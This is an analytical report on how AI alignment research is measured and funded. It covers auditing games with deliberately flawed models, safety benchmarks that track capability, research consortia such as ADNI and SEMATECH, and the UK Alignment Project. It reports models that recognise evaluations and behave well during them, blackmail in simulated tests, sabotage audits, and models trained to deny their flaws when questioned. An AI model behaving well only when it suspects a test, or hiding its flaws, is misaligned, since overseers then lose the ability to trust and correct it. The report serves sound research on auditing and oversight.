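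Marks suggested testing auditors on released models whose faults users later discovered, such as the version of GPT-4o that flattered people. This would show whether an audit finds natural faults, though not how many others it misses. Anthropic has since had an unplanned test of this kind. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that the company's audits would catch a Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage it. The audits did not predict how severe the cybersecurity incidents later that year would be. These incidents don't refute the January result, because the models and the misbehaviour were different, but they show that a good score on planted saboteurs guarantees little about other failures.

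### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the perfect score

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in simulated scenarios where it could do something harmful, such as blackmail an engineer. The measured rate of misalignment had fallen to 0%, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers found the activation patterns that represented this suspicion and suppressed them, the rate rose to about 8%.

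Suppressing part of a model's activity can disrupt other things, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model would behave outside a test. But the rise is good evidence that the model got its perfect score at least partly because it recognized that it was being tested. Anyone who had paid researchers for reducing that score would have paid partly for a model that was better at spotting tests.

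Anthropic has since tried to measure this suspicion directly. It reports that the natural language autoencoder found signs of it in 16% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, even though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and under 1% in real user conversations.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was generally higher on tests than in real use, rose when they strengthened the patterns associated with being tested, and fell when they weakened them. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests. Most alignment measures have had less validation than this, but these checks support using the measure for comparisons more than for absolute figures. In the blackmail test, the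 tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from very long responses.

Auditing games have hardly begun to deal with models that notice an audit and behave well until it is over. Sheshadri's models learned to deny their flaws when questioned, but they did not learn to detect an auditor and change their behavior. An auditing agent that does well against them may do badly against a model that has learned to behave well during audits.

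### When a safety score measures capability

A safety score can also rise because models are getting better at everything. Richard Ren and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, investigated this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They took dozens of language models and combined each one's results on standard capability tests into a single number:

capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃ + …

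Each *z* is the model's result on one test, adjusted so that all the tests use the same scale. The weights *w* capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which turned out to be about three quarters. The researchers then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed the resulting score.

Many benchmarks followed general capability very closely. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement; TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions; and MT-Bench, which scores the quality of models' answers in conversation. A developer could improve all three by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Tests of social bias, however, had only a weak relation to capability, and more capable models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge.

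A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in one respect. But companies will make that improvement anyway because customers want capable models, so paying for it is a poor use of a safety budget. Ren's team recommended developing safety benchmarks that have little correlation with capability.

More recent work suggests that researchers can reduce bad behaviour without relying on general improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise ways to train models against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced these problems while largely preserving general capability. That answers Ren's objection for those ten problems, at least as the benchmarks measure them. But the agents optimised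 directly for public benchmarks. By Goodhart's law, this pressure tends to make a benchmark a less reliable measure, and automated researchers can apply it much faster than people.

A test model's capability can also distort auditing scores. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski's models and found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's general knowledge and how well the logit lens revealed its quirk. The same tool could therefore score higher on a new set of test models because they are built from a better base model.

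### Do scores draw researchers to easy problems?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the demand for visible results has already damaged the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he compares most safety researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice works on getting a model to reveal everything it knows, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on something easier and has modest results to show. He feels he is making progress, and funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he has produced something, but can't easily tell whether it makes humanity safer. If this happens across a field, the field fills with people like Bob, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Wentworth adds that many researchers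 also turn away from the hardest part of a problem as soon as they see it, then find reasons to study an easier version.

The account of selection is plausible and resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort moving to measured tasks. Wentworth largely assumes that this selection has shaped most alignment research. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages.

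Researchers who work without feedback can easily deceive themselves. Marks argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Google DeepMind's pragmatic policy grew out of a case in which an outside task exposed a mistake that the researchers had missed when they relied on their own sense of progress. Wentworth's remedy is also vulnerable to self-deception. He wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, because in his experience they can see where to begin on the hardest problems. But Bob also feels that he is making progress, and Wentworth offers no test that would distinguish a physicist who can see where to begin from one who only thinks so.

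Critics of Marks's proposal replied that a bad measure is worse than none, because it confuses people about what matters. Marks agreed that bad measures do harm and that most researchers should not rush to invent new ones. Marks and the critics disagreed mainly about whether auditing games are a good enough measure. The evidence since then supports using the games to reject tools more than to rank research. If a tool can't find a planted flaw in an undamaged model, there is little reason to expect it to find a natural one, but success in a game is much weaker evidence that it can. A funder that made every project compete on a game's score would repeat the mistake of stopping all work that fails a poor test, and would hurt the kind of work that Alice was attempting.

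### Why too few people build the tests

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain why somebody has to keep rebuilding any test of AI. In their model, the information a test question provides depends on two things:

information = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models. A question so easy that every model gets it right, or so hard that none does, doesn't distinguish between them. Exposure, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far models or their developers have already learned the question or adapted to it.

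The formula is about tests of models, but it also describes the auditing games fairly well. On Sheshadri's document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time, which leaves little room for a better tool to score higher. On the hardest models, no tool raised the agent's success by more than 2.1 percentage points, so results on those models can't show which tool is better either. Exposure is already a problem for the Haiku game, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to choose an auditor that had not learned about the game from the published paper, and each new generation of models is more likely to know it.

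Whoever replaces the worn-out tests has to bear the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a test is worth 20√*I* million to society, and that the builder can keep a fraction α of this value. The builder chooses *I* to maximise

α × 20√*I* − *I*

which gives *I* = 100α². A builder who kept all the value would spend $100 million, leaving society $100 million better off after the cost. One who kept a fifth would spend only $4 million, and society would gain $36 million. The exact figures depend on the shape of the curve, but Esposito and Zhang show that underinvestment follows whenever returns diminish and the builder keeps less than the full value. Their paper also uses data from micro1, a platform for the kind of expert labour that it calls scarce, though this part of the argument doesn't rely on the data.

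Whoever builds a good auditing test for alignment can probably keep only a small fraction of its value. An AI company can use the test on its own models, but its rivals can do the same once the test is public. A harder test may also make the company's models look worse. A firm that sells auditing tools would prefer a test that its own tool does well on. Foundations and governments would benefit from knowing which research works, but each could wait for another to pay.

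Sheshadri's team, which included Anthropic employees, built 56 models for these tests and released them along with its investigating agent. Taylor's and Szablewski's teams released their models too. Anthropic has its own reason to share this work, since outsiders may invent tools that improve its audits. But none of these projects includes the continuing work of training new flawed models, checking them for damage and comparing them with natural failures as AI improves.

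Giving the models away also shortens their useful life, because other developers can adapt to them and later AI systems can learn about them. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping a changing set of questions private while publishing the procedures. They also recommend independent oversight and continuing public or quasi-public funding. For auditing games, this would mean keeping some of the flawed models secret until after each test. The organisation that held them could charge for access, but turning tool developers away would leave fewer people trying to improve the tools.

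## Research consortia in Alzheimer's disease and computer chips

Every AI company would benefit from good auditing tests, but none has much reason to keep building them for the others. Drug companies and chip makers have sometimes dealt with similar problems by forming consortia. The members, usually with government help, jointly pay for precompetitive research, which rivals share because none expects to profit from owning it alone. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) had to build the measure its field lacked. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, had good measures from the start but still struggled to decide what to work on.

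### Why rival drug companies paid for the same brain scans

In the early 2000s, a company testing an Alzheimer's drug had much the same trouble as one testing an antidepressant. Doctors diagnosed the disease mostly by judgement, and trials tracked it with questionnaires about memory and daily tasks. Travaglia and Hoffmann (2024), in *Data sharing as the foundation of discovery*, describe a failed phase III trial in which more than one patient in five turned out to have a different kind of dementia. If a drug does nothing for a fifth of the patients, its average benefit falls to 0.8 of what it would otherwise be. Since the number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the benefit, the company needs

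1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.56

times as many patients, or 56% more.

Brain scans and spinal fluid tests looked like a better way to track Alzheimer's disease. But to learn how the results change as the disease develops, researchers had to follow hundreds of people for years and use the same methods at every hospital. A company that paid for this alone would have given its rivals a better way to run their trials. According to *Centralized Review of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias Biomedical Repositories*, discussions between Neil Buckholtz of the US National Institute on Aging and William Potter of Eli Lilly helped lead to a joint study. It began in 2004, and *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* lists 13 drug companies and two nonprofit foundations among the partners.

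Over nearly two decades, the government paid $145 million, about two thirds of the cost. More than 160 companies, nonprofits and individual donors gave the other $65 million, most of which came from drug companies. The total private contribution was probably less than the cost of one large phase III trial.

Paul Aisen (2011), who worked on the study, described what it measured. The original groups included just over 800 older people with normal memory, mild impairment or mild Alzheimer's. All of them had cognitive tests, blood tests and MRI scans, which show the brain shrinking. More than half had a lumbar puncture to collect spinal fluid for testing. Smaller groups had PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer and can show amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain in Alzheimer's. The researchers repeated the measurements over several years and standardised them so that scans from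 different hospitals could be compared.

The partners also agreed to an unusual rule that gave neither the researchers nor the companies early or exclusive access to the data, and barred anyone from claiming intellectual property in it in advance. *The origins of ADNI* (Potter, Buckholtz and Paul, 2024) credits this rule to a personal decision by the director of the National Institutes of Health. By 2023 researchers had downloaded the data more than 7 million times and published over 4,400 papers with it.

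Some companies paid into ADNI even though those that paid nothing got the same data. Contributors got seats on an advisory board that helped to choose and refine the measurements, and the government gave about two dollars for every dollar they gave. A company with a drug almost ready for trials also had too little time to wait and see whether its rivals would pay. But contributors did not gain control, because company representatives attend the steering committee only as observers, according to ADNI.

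Private funding did not last. For the third phase, which began in 2016, the government expected to pay $40 million, and the foundation that managed the partnership was looking for another $20 million from the private sector (FNIH, 2016). The government alone pays for the fourth phase. Companies may have learned to wait for free data, or they may have needed the study less once it had solved their most pressing problem.

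### How the measurements entered drug trials

Companies now use amyloid scans or spinal-fluid tests to exclude people with other kinds of dementia from their trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on ADNI data when it approved two companies' spinal-fluid tests, according to *Overview of Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and future clinical trials* (2024). ADNI also supplied data for the trials of aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab, three drugs that remove amyloid.

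Scanning patients again during a trial also makes failures more informative. Becker and colleagues had complained that a failed Alzheimer's trial could not show whether the drug had missed its target or the target was wrong. If a scan shows that the amyloid is gone but the patient is no better, the company at least knows that the drug acted on its target.

Travaglia and Hoffmann go further and write that none of the recently approved Alzheimer's drugs would have been possible without the collaboration. They worked for the foundation that managed it for most of its existence. Their claim is too strong, because large companies might eventually have standardised the scans themselves. But companies adopted ADNI's methods almost everywhere even though they were free to ignore them, which is good evidence that the methods were useful.

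### Does removing amyloid help patients?

A company can use amyloid to choose patients for a trial as long as amyloid shows who has the disease. To use amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, the company also needs evidence that lowering it predicts a benefit to patients. ADNI could not provide this evidence because it did not give anyone a drug. It could show that people with more amyloid tend to decline faster, but this would happen whether amyloid caused the damage or was a by-product of it.

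The drug trials were a better test. Biogen ran two nearly identical phase III trials of aducanumab and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. The drug had removed a great deal of amyloid in both trials, but the remaining data showed different clinical results. Patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo in one trial and slightly faster in the other.

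In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it lowered amyloid. The approval procedure accepts a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Three advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

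Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, had a better result. The FDA first approved it in January 2023 for lowering amyloid, and gave it full approval six months later because a large trial had shown that it slowed decline. Roche's gantenerumab, which also removes amyloid, failed both of its final trials. The table gives the average decline in each trial on a scale from 0 to 18, where a higher score means worse dementia.

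| Drug and trial | Patients enrolled | Length | Decline on placebo | Decline on drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE (high dose) | 1,638 | 18 months | 1.74 | 1.35 | 0.39 less |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE (high dose) | 1,647 | 18 months | 1.56 | 1.59 | 0.03 more |
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 1,795 | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.21 | 0.45 less |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 985 | 27 months | 3.65 | 3.35 | about 0.3 less, possibly chance |
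| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 980 | 27 months | 3.01 | 2.82 | about 0.2 less, possibly chance |

On the standard scale for amyloid scans, 100 is typical of mild Alzheimer's. Lecanemab lowered amyloid by 59 points compared with a placebo, and gantenerumab lowered it by 66 and 56 points in its two trials. The two drugs removed about the same amount, but only lecanemab clearly helped patients. Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis argue that gantenerumab removed amyloid too slowly. The difference in benefit could also be due to chance, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

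Sceptics add that lecanemab's benefit of 0.45 points is small, and some researchers estimate that a doctor would not notice a difference of less than about 1 point. Supporters answer that the benefit would grow over the years if the slower decline lasted. About one in eight patients on lecanemab developed brain swelling, which caused most of them no symptoms but can occasionally be fatal. European regulators refused to approve lecanemab in July 2024, then recommended it a few months later for patients whose genes put them at lower risk of swelling.

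Removing amyloid probably helps some patients a little. But the amount removed doesn't predict well how much they benefit, so measuring amyloid is much more useful for choosing patients than for judging drugs. The FDA's approval of aducanumab gave companies a reason to develop more drugs that clear amyloid before anyone had established whether clearing it helped.

A consortium for alignment research would have to watch for the same gap. An internal pattern that usually accompanies deception might help the consortium choose which models to investigate, but it would not show that training the pattern away makes a model honest.

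### SEMATECH moves from making chips to improving machines

Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Motorola, formed SEMATECH in 1987 after Japanese companies had overtaken the American industry in memory chips. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member gave 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. The Department of Defense contributed just under half of an annual budget of roughly $200 million. Members also lent the consortium more than half of its 400 technical staff.

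SEMATECH could use existing measures of progress, because engineers can measure the width of a chip's circuits and count how many chips in a batch work. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, gives the consortium's targets as circuits 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide in 1989, 0.5 in 1991 and 0.35 in 1993.

These targets did not specify what the members should share. The members first planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside SEMATECH, largely on an experimental factory in Austin, Texas, for perfecting new ways of making chips. *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that part of the factory stood empty. Members were spending far more on their own production research than on SEMATECH and would not send their best engineers. The factory also couldn't easily imitate mass production,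 because its charter barred it from making chips for sale.

Meanwhile, American companies were losing the market for chip-making machines. In 1980 the nine largest equipment makers were all American, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese. An internal study in 1989 found that SEMATECH's members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. The consortium therefore moved much of its money to contracts with equipment makers. *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, puts research outside SEMATECH at about 48% of the 1991 budget, while the Los Angeles Times reported that over 60% would go to equipment programmes.

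Chip makers compete on how they make chips, but they buy many of their machines from the same suppliers, so equipment was easier to share. Members still wanted an advantage from what they had paid for. At first, suppliers had to wait a year before selling machines developed with SEMATECH's help to non-members. Suppliers objected because they needed customers worldwide, and in 1991 the members settled for the right to order first. The auditors also found that in many cases members had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems, and had discovered this only by talking to one another.

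SEMATECH lost some members over its new direction. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992 and Harris in 1993, all complaining that the consortium had strayed from developing better ways to make advanced chips and was handing cash to equipment companies. Most smaller companies stayed out because of the dues. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of its sales, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. T. J. Rodgers, head of the chip maker Cypress, called some of SEMATECH's contracts "kick-back contracts" because money flowed back to members that worked with equipment makers. SEMATECH said this money amounted to 4–5% of the value of its equipment contracts.

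None of these complaints was about a missing measure. The companies that left could see what SEMATECH was producing, and they wanted something else.

### What lower research spending can show

Irwin and Klenow asked whether membership had made companies spend more or less on research in total, including their dues. They treated the research that benefits a member as

effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' contributions

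where λ is the government's contribution for each dollar from members, about 1 in this case, and θ is how useful a dollar of SEMATECH's research is to that company. A company with a low θ gains little and may leave, as Micron did.

If SEMATECH mainly got companies to pay for research with large spillovers, which each would otherwise have left to the others, members' total spending should have risen. If it mainly stopped them from all doing the same research separately, spending should have fallen. The economists compared 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each company's age and usual level of spending and for changes across the industry. Members spent between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points less of their sales on research than the comparison predicted. Using 1.4 points and the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion:

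0.014 × $20.7 billion ≈ $290 million

This is the source of their estimate that SEMATECH cut its members' research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that members had saved money mostly by avoiding duplicate research, and argued that companies have a strong incentive to do this without a subsidy.

The comparison included only six of the 14 members because it left out large companies, such as IBM, that did not make most of their money from chips. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been about to cut their research anyway. The economists acknowledged that they could estimate only the difference between members and non-members, so a rise in non-members' spending would look the same as a fall in members' spending.

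In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reworked the numbers and found more basic errors. The original paper had swapped its results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been a fall of about 0.01. When they gave larger companies more weight, they still found a fall of about 1.5 points. But 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. When Flamm and Wang added more chip companies and five more years of data, the estimates became very unstable.

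SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but the data don't support a much stronger conclusion. Lower spending doesn't show that the companies did less useful research or that the subsidy was wasted. Sharing research could have given them the same results for less money. It might also have made some of their own projects worth starting, and the savings could have hidden the added spending on those projects.

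SEMATECH's members kept paying for it after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before, which is better evidence that it was useful to them. By then the subsidy was evidently unnecessary, but no one knows whether 14 rival companies would have formed the consortium in 1987 without it.

SEMATECH's chief executive said in 1991 that it had met most of its technical targets, and the American chip industry recovered. But the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Even with good measures of the technology, the government could not tell how much of the recovery its funding had caused. The auditors noted that Congress had never set criteria for ending the funding.

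### What AI companies could share

Both consortia did their most useful work on a problem that held up all their members, and produced something that no member needed to own. Public money gave rivals a reason to join, and the measure could be checked from outside. AI companies meet some of these conditions better than they meet other conditions.

AI companies share a bottleneck, since none of them has a validated measure of safety. But unlike drug companies, they can sell their products without solving this problem, so they are under less pressure to cooperate. The incidents of 2026 have increased that pressure. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

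The companies could share auditing agents, test models with planted flaws, and methods for checking whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers can build all of these from open models, which do not belong to any of the rival companies in the consortium, just as ADNI's volunteers did not. Training methods that also make a model more attractive to customers are more like a chip maker's production secrets, so companies will probably keep them private.

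Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for Alzheimer's. ADNI's volunteers had the same disease as the patients in drug trials, but a measure that works on an open model may fail on a company's strongest unreleased one. A neutral organisation could run the same tests inside each company and publish only how well the tests worked, without revealing the models or training methods. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes Dario Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, which would make such testing possible. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without exchanging them, but they used only models already available to the public.

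Public money would be a weak incentive for the largest AI companies. The government's $100 million a year mattered to chip makers in 1987, but Anthropic spent about that much on computing every two days in the first half of 2026. Universities and the neutral organisation would benefit more because they have far less money of their own. Governments could also offer companies things they can't buy, such as clearer legal protection or classified information about threats.

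Companies that lead a research consortium will probably choose research that helps them soon. In 1992 the Defense Department proposed moving SEMATECH's grant to competitive projects that better served its own needs. SEMATECH officials worried that this would replace technology that companies could use in two or three years with research that might take more than ten. IFP's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) recommended that a newer American chip consortium use its first five years of public funding to build its own facilities and set an independent agenda, so that companies would not capture it. A company-led alignment consortium would probably have a horizon similar to that of Anthropic's interpretability team, which is 6 to 18 months. ADNI's arrangement, in which companies give advice but have no vote on the steering committee, would protect longer-term research better.

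AI companies most obviously lack an outside check on their measures. Drug trials eventually compared amyloid levels with what happened to patients, and a chip maker could find out whether a new machine worked by using it. An alignment consortium would need an outsider to keep a set of flawed models secret, test the measures on them, and compare the results with failures in real use. For that comparison, companies would have to report their models' misbehaviour in detail, including cases that embarrassed them or might lead to a lawsuit. They might agree to do this confidentially, but few would if their rivals didn't.

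### Where antitrust law draws the line

American law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, but it allows joint research. SEMATECH operated under a 1984 law that gave registered research consortia partial protection from antitrust lawsuits. Courts must weigh a registered project's benefits against its harm to competition, and anyone who wins an antitrust lawsuit against it recovers only the actual loss instead of three times as much. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that the current version of the law protects AI companies only in part.

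There is also little official guidance. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* reported in July 2026 that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were working on new ones.

In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let AI companies hold certain conversations about safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also asking for new regulations, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. The Indian Express reported that antitrust experts also criticised the proposal, because legal doctrines already allow companies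 to coordinate on preventing catastrophes.

Antitrust law probably allows companies to cooperate on measurement research. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. It also describes a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. A shared set of flawed models would similarly contain technical information without those commercial details. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, although a favourable answer would not stop a customer or a competitor from suing.

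An agreement to slow development or delay a release is much riskier, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, whatever its purpose. A shared measure could create the same risk. As aicentral warns, if the largest companies agree that no model may go on sale until it reaches a certain score, they influence when a smaller rival can sell its model. A company that helped design the test might also know how to make its own model pass.

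A consortium could avoid most of this by developing and validating tests without deciding what score is good enough. Each company could then decide for itself when to release a model, or a government could set a minimum score for all of them. ADNI divided the work similarly. Its researchers standardised the amyloid scan and left regulators, who weren't selling the drugs, to decide how much weight to give a lower reading. The FDA may still have decided badly in the case of aducanumab.

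## The UK's Alignment Project and the nonprofit Resolution

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, is the closest thing so far to a consortium for alignment research. Governments, AI companies and charities pooled money, and the institute chose which outside researchers should get it. It had to pick from more than 800 proposals with no validated measure of what any of them might achieve. Within months of the institute announcing the first grants, its chief scientist and other alignment researchers began leaving for Resolution, a new nonprofit they had helped to found. Resolution now has a single charitable grant more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project.

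### How the institute chose 60 projects

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. They could also list five earlier pieces of work. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the criteria for judging these submissions. Assessors asked whether a proposal was relevant to the institute's research priorities, feasible within its time and budget, more than an incremental improvement, and likely to produce something others could use. They also asked whether the team had the skills and record to deliver it.

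An assessor can answer all five questions from a proposal and a list of publications, without estimating how much the research would reduce the danger from AI. Nobody could have checked such an estimate.

Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor assigned by the institute. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Under the guidance, sponsors could not sit on the final panel, which was sensible because they would probably favor the proposals they had worked on.

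In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute reported that it received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage, for which the institute's timetable allowed one week. The error rate of that first screening is unknown. The institute could learn something about it by funding a few randomly chosen rejected proposals, although it would still need a way to compare the results.

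Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, with £27 million going to 60 projects. Some recipients also got computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers.

The institute described three of the winners. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives to set for AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Theirs follows a known probability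 distribution, which might let developers predict and steer the outcome of training.

No single score could rank these projects. Silverstein and Ganguli can find out fairly soon whether their optimiser works on a larger network, but a theory of institutions for AI may go untested for years. So the institute followed the first half of Kenneth Arrow's advice, which was to start many lines of research.

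Dropping the weaker projects is harder. The institute normally pays its researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and at the end it checks whether they delivered what they had promised. That protects public money from researchers who do nothing. But a team can meet every milestone of a project that was never going to help, and a team that finds a better question halfway through has a reason to stick to the old one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its biologists much more freedom to change direction.

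### Who paid, and what became of the second round

The fund opened with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million by the time the institute announced the grants on 20 February 2026. Public money came from the institute, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia. The corporate backers were OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The other backers were mostly charities and investment funds, such as Schmidt Sciences and the Safe AI Fund.

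The institute gave a figure for only one contribution in its announcement, £5.6 million from OpenAI. Companies therefore gave at least 21% of the total, and probably a good deal more, since three other companies contributed. The public share could be most of the remainder or much less. The fund is therefore poor evidence of how much governments are willing to pay for such projects, though it is a useful example of how a government might choose them.

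The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, which promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March the institute still expected to reopen applications that summer, according to *Our priority research areas*. By August it was telling applicants on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but expected to offer other academic grants.

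The institute gave no reason. Lack of government interest is an unlikely explanation, because in October the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is more than four times the Alignment Project's budget, but the Treasury did not mention alignment grants. The institute's leadership had also been changing. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott, and in August 2026 the institute named Henry de Zoete as director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The departure of the researchers who ran the first round is perhaps the most likely explanation, but the only evidence is the timing.

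### What donors could still shape

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI wrote that its $7.5 million let the institute fund more proposals that had already passed review, and did not influence how the institute selected projects. At the average grant size, OpenAI's share would cover about 12 of the 60 projects.

The dates support this account. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, posted in November 2025 that his team had reviewed the applications and found about 100 that were very promising, but was £13–17 million short (Irving, 2025). OpenAI announced its grant three months later, so the grant could not have influenced the shortlist, though it could in principle have influenced which shortlisted projects got money. The institute could show whether it did by publishing the reviewers' ranking from before the new donors joined alongside the final list.

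Donors have other ways to influence a fund. The institute's guidance allowed each funder to review applications and score them "according to their own criteria". OpenAI says it didn't do this, but the rule applied to every backer, including Anthropic and Amazon, which had been in the coalition from the start. A company could give high scores to the projects it liked and leave someone else to pay for the rest, without having to block a critical project.

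Donors also decide whether to give again, so an official who hopes for another £5.6 million may hesitate to fund a team that wants to show OpenAI's main safety method failing, even if nobody at OpenAI has asked for anything. A company that gives computing credits or access to its models also affects which experiments researchers can run. There is no sign that either influence distorted the first round. A good test would be whether any of the 60 projects produces results that embarrass a donor, and whether that donor gives again.

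Personal connections may matter more than grants. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded one of the organisations it funds. Alignment is a small field, and a board without such ties might know much less about it, but the institute did not explain in its announcement how it handled the conflict. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, another of the fund's public backers, when he took a job at Anthropic. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, but he resigned from ARIA within five days of joining the company, following pressure from Parliament, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

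### Resolution's $160 million

Irving left the institute in 2026 and became chief scientist of Resolution, which originally launched as Sequent. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team. Four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

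Resolution's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation behind most charitable spending on AI safety. Its $160 million grant is the foundation's largest for AI safety so far, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, some of which it will pass on to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, Resolution said when it announced the grant.

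Neither condition depends on what the researchers find, so they avoid the pressure that Goodhart's law predicts when a funder pays for a score. Coefficient can also verify both conditions, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept its promise of a fifth of its computing power. The conditions protect Coefficient from giving Resolution money it can't use, but not from backing a programme that won't work, because a team can hire brilliant people and use a great many chips without making progress.

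It would also be hard to tell if Resolution had failed. It hopes either to increase confidence that alignment will work or to find obstacles that show why it is hard, and both results would be valuable. It would fail if it produced many respectable papers that did neither, but a funder might take years to recognise this. Other donors may apply a stricter test, since Resolution intends to seek larger sums from a mixture of sources once it has shown that partly automated research succeeds.

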